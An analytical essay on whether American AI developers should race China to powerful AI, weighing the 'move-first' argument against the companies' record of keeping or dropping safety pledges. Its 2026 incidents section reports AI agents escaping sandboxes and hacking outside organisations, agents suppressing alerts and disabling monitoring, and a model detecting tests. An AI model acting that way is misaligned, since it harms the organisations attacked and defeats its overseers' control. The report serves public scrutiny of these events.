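# Whether Silicon Valley can be trusted with powerful AI more than rival states

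## The argument and the terms it depends on

The move-first argument is the claim that American developers, despite their own weak ethical record, should build powerful artificial intelligence (AI) before rival states do, because the rivals are less constrained. People use it in disputes over regulation, computer chip sales and whether AI development should slow down. "Silicon Valley" is shorthand for these developers, the few companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The rival is nearly always China. The AI they are competing to build is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers focus instead on "superintelligence", AI far more capable than any human, and others use the terms "powerful"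 or "transformative" AI, but the argument has the same structure.

In its everyday form, the argument is that somebody will build powerful AI, and Silicon Valley should build it first because, though its developers may be flawed, the alternative is developers who answer to an authoritarian government. Max Tegmark, a physicist and critic of this reasoning, describes a camp within the AI safety community that makes a similar case, holding that superintelligence is inevitable and so it is better for one's own group to build it. Stated in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

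1. Someone will soon build very powerful AI.
2. The American companies best placed to build it have a weak ethical record.
3. Rival states and their developers are less constrained.
4. Whoever is first gains a lasting advantage.
5. Moving first does not create dangers as great as those it averts.
6. So the American companies should move first.

Step 2 doesn't support the conclusion and, if anything, counts against it. A speaker includes it to concede the listener's objection before outweighing it with step 3. The conclusion depends on the other premises. Nobody would need to hurry if nobody were about to build very powerful AI, and a slower, more careful developer could come second without disaster if the first builder gained only a passing advantage. The dangers of hurrying come in at step 5: accidents, loss of control over the systems, and a rival who responds by racing harder.

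Advocates seldom lay these premises out one by one. Mateusz, in an analysis written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, separates four theses that advocates usually combine: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage (a technological advantage large enough to dominate all rivals); that it would be good for the United States to be the first to hold one; that the United States can gain it soon enough to justify the investment; and that racing remains its best option even after rivals react. The six steps omit the second thesis, that American dominance would be good. This leaves a gap in the argument, because someone can agree that China would use such power worse than the United States would and still doubt that anyone should have it.

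### Who has advanced which steps

The early versions of the argument were about ordinary great-power competition. In 2020 the US House Armed Services Committee urged the country to win "the AI race". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence followed a year later with a report whose lead author was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Xue and Guo recount in *AI Cold War with China?* that the commission described China's rise within twenty years from a non-competitor to a near peer and concluded that America had to win. Schmidt also gave the bluntest version of step 3 when he said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." It was still unclear what winning meant, and Mateusz notes that for years such talk could refer either to world domination or to one more economic contest.

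The debate over regulating AI brought the argument to a wider public in 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that May that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry so much that China or somebody else would make faster progress. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that carried the argument through to step 6. He called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest single risk of the technology. Fortune (2023) reported that he closed with a call for American and Western dominance and the words "We win, they lose". According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he advised that large companies and startups build aggressively and that government keep out of their way. He had little difficulty with step 5 because he already thought many of the claims about AI's dangers were mistaken.

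Mateusz dates the argument's current prominence to 2024 and credits it mainly to two essays. One is *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues for step 4 by analogy with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of two or three decades destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years, or perhaps even months, would be equally decisive. For step 3, he cites the Chinese government's record of mass surveillance and internment, and adds that robotic police and AI informers would prevent the kinds of coups and uprisings that ended earlier dictatorships.

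Aschenbrenner's treatment of step 5 is the most developed of any proponent's. He accepts that superintelligence may escape control, and he thinks the danger lies in a close race. In his view, a country two months ahead has no margin for safety and will rush, while a country two years ahead can spend, say, six months of its lead on making its systems safe. This defence works only if the lead is long and the leader chooses to spend it on safety, and following the advice to move first does not ensure either. Aschenbrenner also invests in AI and so has money at stake, as Axios pointed out in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

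The other essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that backed the coalition. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, used the same polite term, and that others in private called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel. It explicitly defends step 1, arguing that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is untenable because the recipe is simple and authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" if the democracies stopped.

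Washington adopted the same language. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan and called victory imperative for the United States and its allies. That plan made the national-security framing official policy. This framing presents AI development mainly as a contest between states on which a country's safety depends.

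Companies had been moving in the same direction. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic listed the need for democracies to lead first among the issues it wanted the next summit to address. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May, makes the case much more fully. It argues that democracies must stay ahead because the political systems in which the most advanced AI originates will shape the rules for its use everywhere. Authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers, who are expensive and sometimes refuse orders, but powerful AI may remove that need.

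Anthropic then sketches two versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It has also curbed distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. In the second, Washington has done neither, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Beijing uses them for repression at home, hacking abroad and cheap exports to poorer countries. Anthropic offers these scenarios as illustrations and gives no probabilities for them. It is also an interested party, because the laboratories it wants Washington to hold back are its competitors.

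The paper does not fit the six steps exactly. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic instead describes a continuing contest on several fronts, including how fast each economy adopts AI and whose products the rest of the world buys. This is a softer version of step 4 than Aschenbrenner's, although Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to compound into a durable lead in AI. Anthropic agrees with Aschenbrenner on step 5, worrying that in a neck-and-neck contest companies would release models before prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

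Anthropic's recommendations also show that the argument contains two policies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that anyone who wants to race has reason both to avoid slowing their own development and to slow their competitor's. Anthropic mostly recommends ways to slow the competitor: stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres and punish distillation. A person can support all of these and still think that American companies should go more slowly, so supporting export controls does not commit them to step 6.

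### Who concedes the weak record

Most proponents do not accept step 2 or do not mention it. Anthropic claims nearly the reverse, that Chinese laboratories have weaker safety practices than American ones. Two proponents come closer to accepting step 2.

Aschenbrenner (2024) faults the companies for incompetence. He says the leading American laboratories "treat security as an afterthought" and are practically handing their secrets to China. He therefore reaches a different conclusion from step 6, that America should go first but the companies should not be in charge when it does. In a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, he calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, and compares the idea to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

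Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, comes closer still. He ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, from most to least worrying: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. These companies control the data centres and the models, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users whom they could in principle manipulate. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance is enough to deal with this risk. But he is warning about what AI companies could do, and does not say that they have behaved badly so far, which is what step 2 asserts.

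The concession therefore comes mainly from people who are not proponents of the argument. Including it makes the argument harder to dismiss, because a critic who proves every charge against the companies has established only step 2 and would still have to answer steps 3, 4 and 5.

### Trust and constraint

The word "trust" can mean relying on someone, believing that they are competent and honest, or having recourse if they fail. Each can easily exist without the others. Suppose a driver's brakes fail near a small town with one garage. She relies on the mechanic because she has no other way of getting home. She may have no opinion of his skill and honesty, or a low one. Whether she could do anything about a botched repair depends more on receipts, licensing rules and courts than on his character.

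Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust" distinguished trust from mere reliance by the fact that people can feel betrayed, rather than just disappointed, when their trust fails. Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that the sensible goal is to place trust in those who deserve it, rather than to increase trust for its own sake, and that people need some means of checking who deserves it.

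Much of the world's population relies on the AI companies in the driver's first sense. People who never chose the developers and could not replace them will live with what they build. Their reliance is not evidence that the companies are competent or well-meaning. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to improve the targeting of drones. They had the fuller sense in mind when they wrote to their chief executive that "Every one of our users is trusting us." About 4,500 employees signed the letter, by Xue and Guo's count, and Google let the contract lapse, so the staff were able to hold the company to account on that one contract.

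It also matters whether the judgement is comparative. The driver may be right that this garage is better than the one in the next town and still be foolish to take a mountain road without testing the brakes. Step 3 requires only that the rivals are worse. Step 5 requires more, because the dangers of moving first depend on how well the American companies actually build and control their systems, not on how they compare with rivals.

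Constraint means anything that limits what a developer or government does with AI: law, courts, elections, internal rules, public pressure or a shortage of chips. Like accountability, it is separate from good character, so an ill-meaning actor can be tightly constrained while a well-meaning one is hardly constrained at all. Not every constraint protects the public. For example, a rule that forbids a chatbot to criticise the ruling party constrains its developer. A lack of hardware is also a constraint, and Anthropic itself argues at length that Chinese laboratories cannot get enough chips. By that measure they are more constrained than their American counterparts, which conflicts with a loose reading of step 3. Step 3 must therefore mean only that less stands in the way of a rival who wants to put AI to harmful use.

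### The actors under comparison

The phrase "Silicon Valley against China" compares a group of companies with a state. This is misleading because Chinese frontier models also come from companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, and American companies also serve a state. Google returned to military work after the 2018 protest, and Xue and Guo report that in December 2022 it shared a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Amodei writes that Anthropic considers it important to provide AI to the intelligence and defence agencies of the United States and its allies. Aschenbrenner calls such work a duty in *The Free World Must Prevail*.

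The fair comparison is between American developers together with the US government and Chinese developers together with the party-state, meaning China's government and the Communist Party that directs it, taken as one actor. It should cover both how far each government restrains its companies and how far anything restrains that government, since a country can have strong restraints of one kind and weak restraints of the other. Xue and Guo read Chinese policy documents as showing that the party-state regulates corporate AI heavily and inspects it for conformity with party ideals, yet places few limits on its own use of the technology. If they are right, a Chinese developer could face stricter rules than an American one, while the Chinese government faces weaker rules than the US government. Their paper argues for open American debate about AI ethics and relies more on published policy than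 on observed practice, so it can help frame the question but cannot settle it.

Pairing the actors also makes the government's conduct relevant to step 2. The more the government decides how people may use a company's models, the more its conduct matters and the less the company's ethics do. Amodei ranks democratic governments above AI companies among his worries. He reasons that because AI tools need few people to operate them, they might let a government get around the safeguards that stop its army and intelligence services from turning on the population. He adds that some democracies are already losing those safeguards.

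China dominates the debate because it alone meets several conditions. According to Anthropic, it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories pursuing the frontier. Amodei adds that it has an autocratic government and an existing high-tech surveillance state. He says North Korea is more repressive but has almost no AI industry, and that the large data centres in some undemocratic countries could run frontier models but would not enable their governments to develop better ones. Aschenbrenner does worry that North Korea and Iran could steal American models.

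These reasons explain why people name China as the rival, but they do not establish that China is trying to reach AGI first. Without that, the argument loses its urgency. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the racing view separately assumes that some other actor is already racing or is likely to start.

### Good for a nation or good for the world

"America should win" can mean that Americans would gain by winning or that the world would. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate these claims and concentrate on the first. In this self-interested version, a nation should speed up its AI development because it will be safer and richer if it reaches AGI before its competitors. They model the reasoning as a game between two countries, in which higher numbers mean better results.

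| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. If B holds back, A does better by racing (4 instead of 3). If B races, A also does better by racing (2 instead of 0). The same holds for B, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this model in order to argue against it, and they deny that the real payoffs come in this order.

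The table applies whichever country is A. A strategist in Beijing can use the same reasoning to conclude that China should move first. Neither side needs step 3, because a foreign power able to dominate everyone would be a threat even if it were reasonably well behaved. The companies' ethical records don't matter to the argument either, except where carelessness would harm the racing country itself.

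The moral version, which includes steps 2 and 3, lacks this symmetry. It claims that the world as a whole does better if this particular nation wins, so it needs a reason why American victory would be much better for non-Americans. The usual reason is that liberal democracies are less likely to abuse overwhelming power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner offers a more careful one. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he puts his faith in systems that allow experiment, competition and the correction of errors, rather than in the superiority of American values.

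That argument relies on constraint, but an advantage large enough to dominate every rival would remove much of the competition that Aschenbrenner prizes. Mateusz warns of a related danger, that winning would concentrate power in a small group of the US government and allied developers and so erode the democracy that the race was meant to protect. A writer in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects to the premise, accusing Amodei of sorting the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while supplying the American military. The charge is partly unfair, given where democracies stand on Amodei's own list and his call for an absolute bar on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. But he favours arming the democracies now, before those limits are in place.

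An American official could act on the self-interested version alone. But someone in Nairobi or São Paulo would need the moral version to want American companies to move first, and with it some assurance about how the American government and its companies would behave once no rival could stop them.

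## How American AI companies have kept their ethical commitments

Step 2 of the argument, the concession about the companies' ethics, is persuasive largely because of the history of social media. In March 2018 the chairman of a United Nations fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining role" in the violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Facebook admitted later that year that it had done too little to stop people using its platform to incite the violence. The same spring, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never dealt with it. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. These cases show that a large American technology company could neglect serious harms while it was growing, and that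 regulators reacted late. They are weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different founders and products and presented themselves from the start as more careful than earlier firms. A fairer test is to compare the AI developers' promises about AI with what they then did.

### Military work

In June 2018, in response to a staff protest against Project Maven, Google published a set of AI principles with a list of things it would not build, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post, writing that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. In the new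 principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it is free to do much that the old list ruled out.

Google justified withdrawing an ethical commitment with a short version of the move-first argument. Accepting that argument can make the companies' record worse, because a company that believes it must stay ahead of a worse rival always has a reason to drop whatever slows it down. Its proponents weigh the companies' record against the danger from China as if the record were fixed.

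OpenAI changed its military policy a year before Google. On 10 January 2024 it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. It did not draw attention to the change, which the news site The Intercept reported two days later. OpenAI then said it had wanted clearer, more general rules, and that some national-security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with a Pentagon research agency, fitted its mission. By the end of 2024 it had a partnership with the defence company Anduril on systems to stop drones, and in June 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

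Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that assesses AI companies' safety, told Axios that companies had once broadly prohibited military work and "Boy oh boy has that changed" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Anthropic, however, kept some limits on military use, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner defends the military work itself, and a critic who thinks democracies need good weapons may regard the 2018 pledge as the mistake. Even so, the two reversals show that a published prohibition does little to bind the company that wrote it. Withdrawing a promise is more honest than secretly breaking it, but an engineer who joined Google because of the pledge was no better protected in 2025 than if the company had ignored it.

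### OpenAI's structure and its promise of computing power

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit organisation that hoped to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and to end the nonprofit's control over it. Sam Altman again cited the need for capital, saying investors wanted ordinary shares.

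In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the company. The restructuring, completed that October, removed the cap on returns and left the nonprofit with the power to appoint the board and about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI therefore gave up one of its founding restraints and kept another only after public officials with legal powers over charities became involved.

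Another OpenAI promise comes closer to an outright breach. In July 2023 the company said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Every team in an AI company competes for compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. The superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a Fortune report that the team never received the promised share, and suggest that OpenAI's whole plan for aligning more powerful systems may be obsolete.

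The wording of OpenAI's pledge makes the breach hard to prove. The company had set no yearly schedule, so a team that got little computing power in its first year might still have got its full share by the fourth. It had also not promised to publish figures. But OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of announcing it, and spreading the team's work across the company does not explain what happened to the computing power.

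### Rules for when to stop

The pledges most relevant to the move-first argument are in the companies' safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These rules are supposed to make rapid development safer by committing the company in advance to stopping at the right moment.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its version, the Preparedness Framework, to say that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It thus reserved the right to lower its standards openly, within limits it would judge for itself. The podcast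 host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) paraphrases the clause as a warning that if others cut corners, OpenAI might have to as well. She leaves out the conditions but is right about the incentive. While a company holds back, rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to be the first to slow down, even if all of them may want a slowdown.

Anthropic's change was larger. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and said the rules would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. That commitment earned the company much of its reputation for caution. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to pause regardless of what other developers did, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to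 avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

That reason may be true, since a pause by one company does little if four others carry on. But it was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and already had several competitors. By 2026 the models had become much more capable, which made it more likely that the company would have to honour its commitment.

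The critics' most prominent attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while racing to build the technology it warns about. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led the campaign and reports more than 1,000 signatories in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and range from people who want AI development to stop to people who want it to go faster. Some have founded competing AI companies. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is harder to defend, since the company published the new policy and its reasons.

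Anthropic replaced the pledge with public goals and regular risk reports. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is an archive of past goals and what became of them. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to report such weaknesses. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic kept this promise, though it assessed the result itself. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company has also promised a policy on how fast research itself should go. So within eight months of removing its commitment to pause, Anthropic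 had concluded that rules about individual models might not be enough without rules about the speed of research.

Axios reports that seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Several of them have long warned about advanced AI, and the group worked mostly from public documents, so they may have underrated precautions that companies keep private. Public documents are still the right evidence for what the companies had publicly committed to.

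OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's revision apply to American and foreign competitors alike, so a developer in California could trigger a loosening of safeguards just as a Chinese one could.

### How the companies handled the 2026 incidents

In 2026 several companies discovered that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers without permission. Most of the break-ins happened during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The incidents are evidence about the companies' competence, and their behaviour afterwards also shows something about their honesty.

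In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be isolated, and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. That was quick by the standards of corporate security, but Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

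Other developers took longer to disclose break-ins. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, which it declined to identify. Anthropic found the hacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and the earliest hack dated from April. In August, Meta blamed a similar break-in on a configuration mistake during testing by Irregular, an outside security firm. Only after the Wall Street Journal inquired did Google report, on 18 September, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

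A gap of three or four months can mean that a company was hiding something or that it had not noticed. Anthropic's account suggests that it had not noticed, since its staff had to search old records to find the break-ins. That reflects well on its honesty but poorly on its control over its systems. Google looks less candid, because it disclosed its case after a journalist had asked about it. No developer came forward about a later attempt to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, made the attempt public in late September and wrote that the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, though it could not confidently attribute them.

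OpenAI did a good deal to repair the damage. It published technical findings, let outside researchers examine what had happened and searched its records for other cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified the repairs.

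California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes his charge that the company built agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and says it was one of 80 known incidents. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping while it assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order changes and make the company surrender profits from the risky practices. OpenAI says he is singling it out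 for a problem every major laboratory has found.

No court has ruled on these allegations. If Bonta can prove that the company ignored warnings, that would be more damaging than the break-in itself, because it would mean the company's public assurances were false when it gave them. Some of his other evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A developer that never searches its records will have no such incidents to report, so counting incidents puts more candid companies at some disadvantage. A clean record at a less forthcoming company is therefore not evidence of better conduct.

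Four advocacy groups had filed a wider suit four days earlier. The Center for AI Safety reports that the groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, of unlawfully building systems the companies do not know how to control. The plaintiffs quote the companies' own leaders on how dangerous the technology is.

### What the companies held back

The record also includes occasions when companies stopped or delayed work that would have made them money. The main ones in 2026 were these.

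| Month | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities | Selected organisations got access from the start |
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
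| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least six weeks |

A company's restraint is good evidence of its character only if it was voluntary, it required a sacrifice, and outsiders can check that it happened. None of the five cases easily meets all three conditions.

Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model by holding back Mythos Preview. It instead let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software, so it still gained customers' goodwill and a good deal of attention. OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. That is plausible, though the pause lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after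 11-day pause over security concerns*. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, because a finished model earns nothing until it is released. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the safety concerns that stopped the launch.

It is harder to estimate how much Anthropic lost by its November delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. However, one morning's trading is poor evidence of long-run losses, and rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating at the same time. The company also said it was moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it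 had already moved. If they stay there, Anthropic will lose more from the move than from the delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and often criticises the company, partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so really harms it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into decisions by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see.

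No law required any of these measures, but OpenAI was partly keeping a promise in August. It had found preliminary evidence that a new model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that point. This is the best single piece of evidence that a safety framework can work, because OpenAI wrote the rule before it knew which model would trigger it and slowed down when one did. OpenAI also told the White House, a step that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes as voluntary.

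Along with the pause, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It began releasing Astra in early September. Rodriguez reports that researchers who tested the model found it could tell it was being tested about half the time, which makes its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. A pause gives time for safety work, but in this case the company itself decided how much evidence of safety it needed before release.

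The Hugging Face attack also put pressure on OpenAI. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack and the evidence about Astra as the two developments behind its concern. The September pause followed another containment failure, in which a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. Any responsible firm should stop after an accident, so the pause is weaker evidence of restraint than stopping beforehand would have been.

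Anthropic presented its November delay as a precaution, which is rarer than a delay prompted by an incident. The timing leaves some doubt. The company announced it 11 days after its stock-market debut, when more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters, and shortly after the public statement against it. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. Amodei says he changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had begun to advance drastically faster since the summer and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Public pressure and a sincere change of mind may both have played a part, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

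All the training pauses are hard for outsiders to verify, because training happens out of public view. OpenAI restarted training its most capable models on 1 October but did not tell the public until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could not know that the pause had ended. Anthropic's delay is even harder to check, because only Anthropic knows when the training would otherwise have begun. A pause in releases is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. Eadicicco (2026) reports one in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which says that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Both companies have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them, but researchers said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's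 scheme offers much less access than Altman had pledged.

### Stronger incentives and a divided industry

Every pause so far has lasted days or weeks. These pauses don't show whether the companies would accept a long one if they might permanently lose the lead by stopping, and a pause is likely to put a company further behind in future than it does now. Rodriguez explains that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors gain about a month. But if a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies might make several months' progress in that time and improve as they went. Companies call this process, in which AI models build their more capable successors, recursive self-improvement. How far it will go is uncertain, but even a partial version would mean that a company loses more ground with each week of pausing than it did in 2026.

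Investors add to this pressure. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from its share sale, at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, and investors who pay that much expect growth. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic told them its accelerating development was "strengthening our leadership position". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that earlier in the year some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, although another found the warnings credible. Shareholders may also come to value caution, as the rise in November suggests, particularly if they expect accidents to bring lawsuits and regulation. That would help companies make short delays that reassure customers, but it would help less with an open-ended halt that let a competitor take the market.

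The companies' rules are a more direct guide to what they will do than their past conduct. OpenAI has written that it may relax its safeguards if a competitor does without them, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to stop even if others continue. These positions suggest that both would pause briefly, especially after an accident, but would resist stopping for long while a serious rival continues. Amodei now proposes that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly measures how much longer a company will wait if its competitors must wait too.

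Both leading companies say much the same. In late November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, partly so that developers who put safety first would not lose out. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Shared limits could also benefit companies that are already ahead by slowing challengers. Even so, these statements are an unusual admission from the people the public would have to rely on under the move-first argument.

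"Silicon Valley" is also too broad a term for companies with such different records. OpenAI disclosed its worst incident within about ten days, while Google took about four months to disclose a lesser one. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge and later delayed its own training, while OpenAI kept the relevant part of its framework and then began rewriting it. The companies are also divided internally. OpenAI's researchers helped stop a release, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at the protest on the day the company's shares began trading. The companies differ enough that a person could reasonably trust one with a dangerous model and not another.

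Step 6 does not allow for that choice. It recommends that American companies go first, and the first to get there will be the fastest, which may not be the one with the best record. How careful the more careful developers are also depends on the less careful ones, since each has said that it will watch what its competitors do before deciding how cautious it can be.

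## How far China's developers and government are constrained

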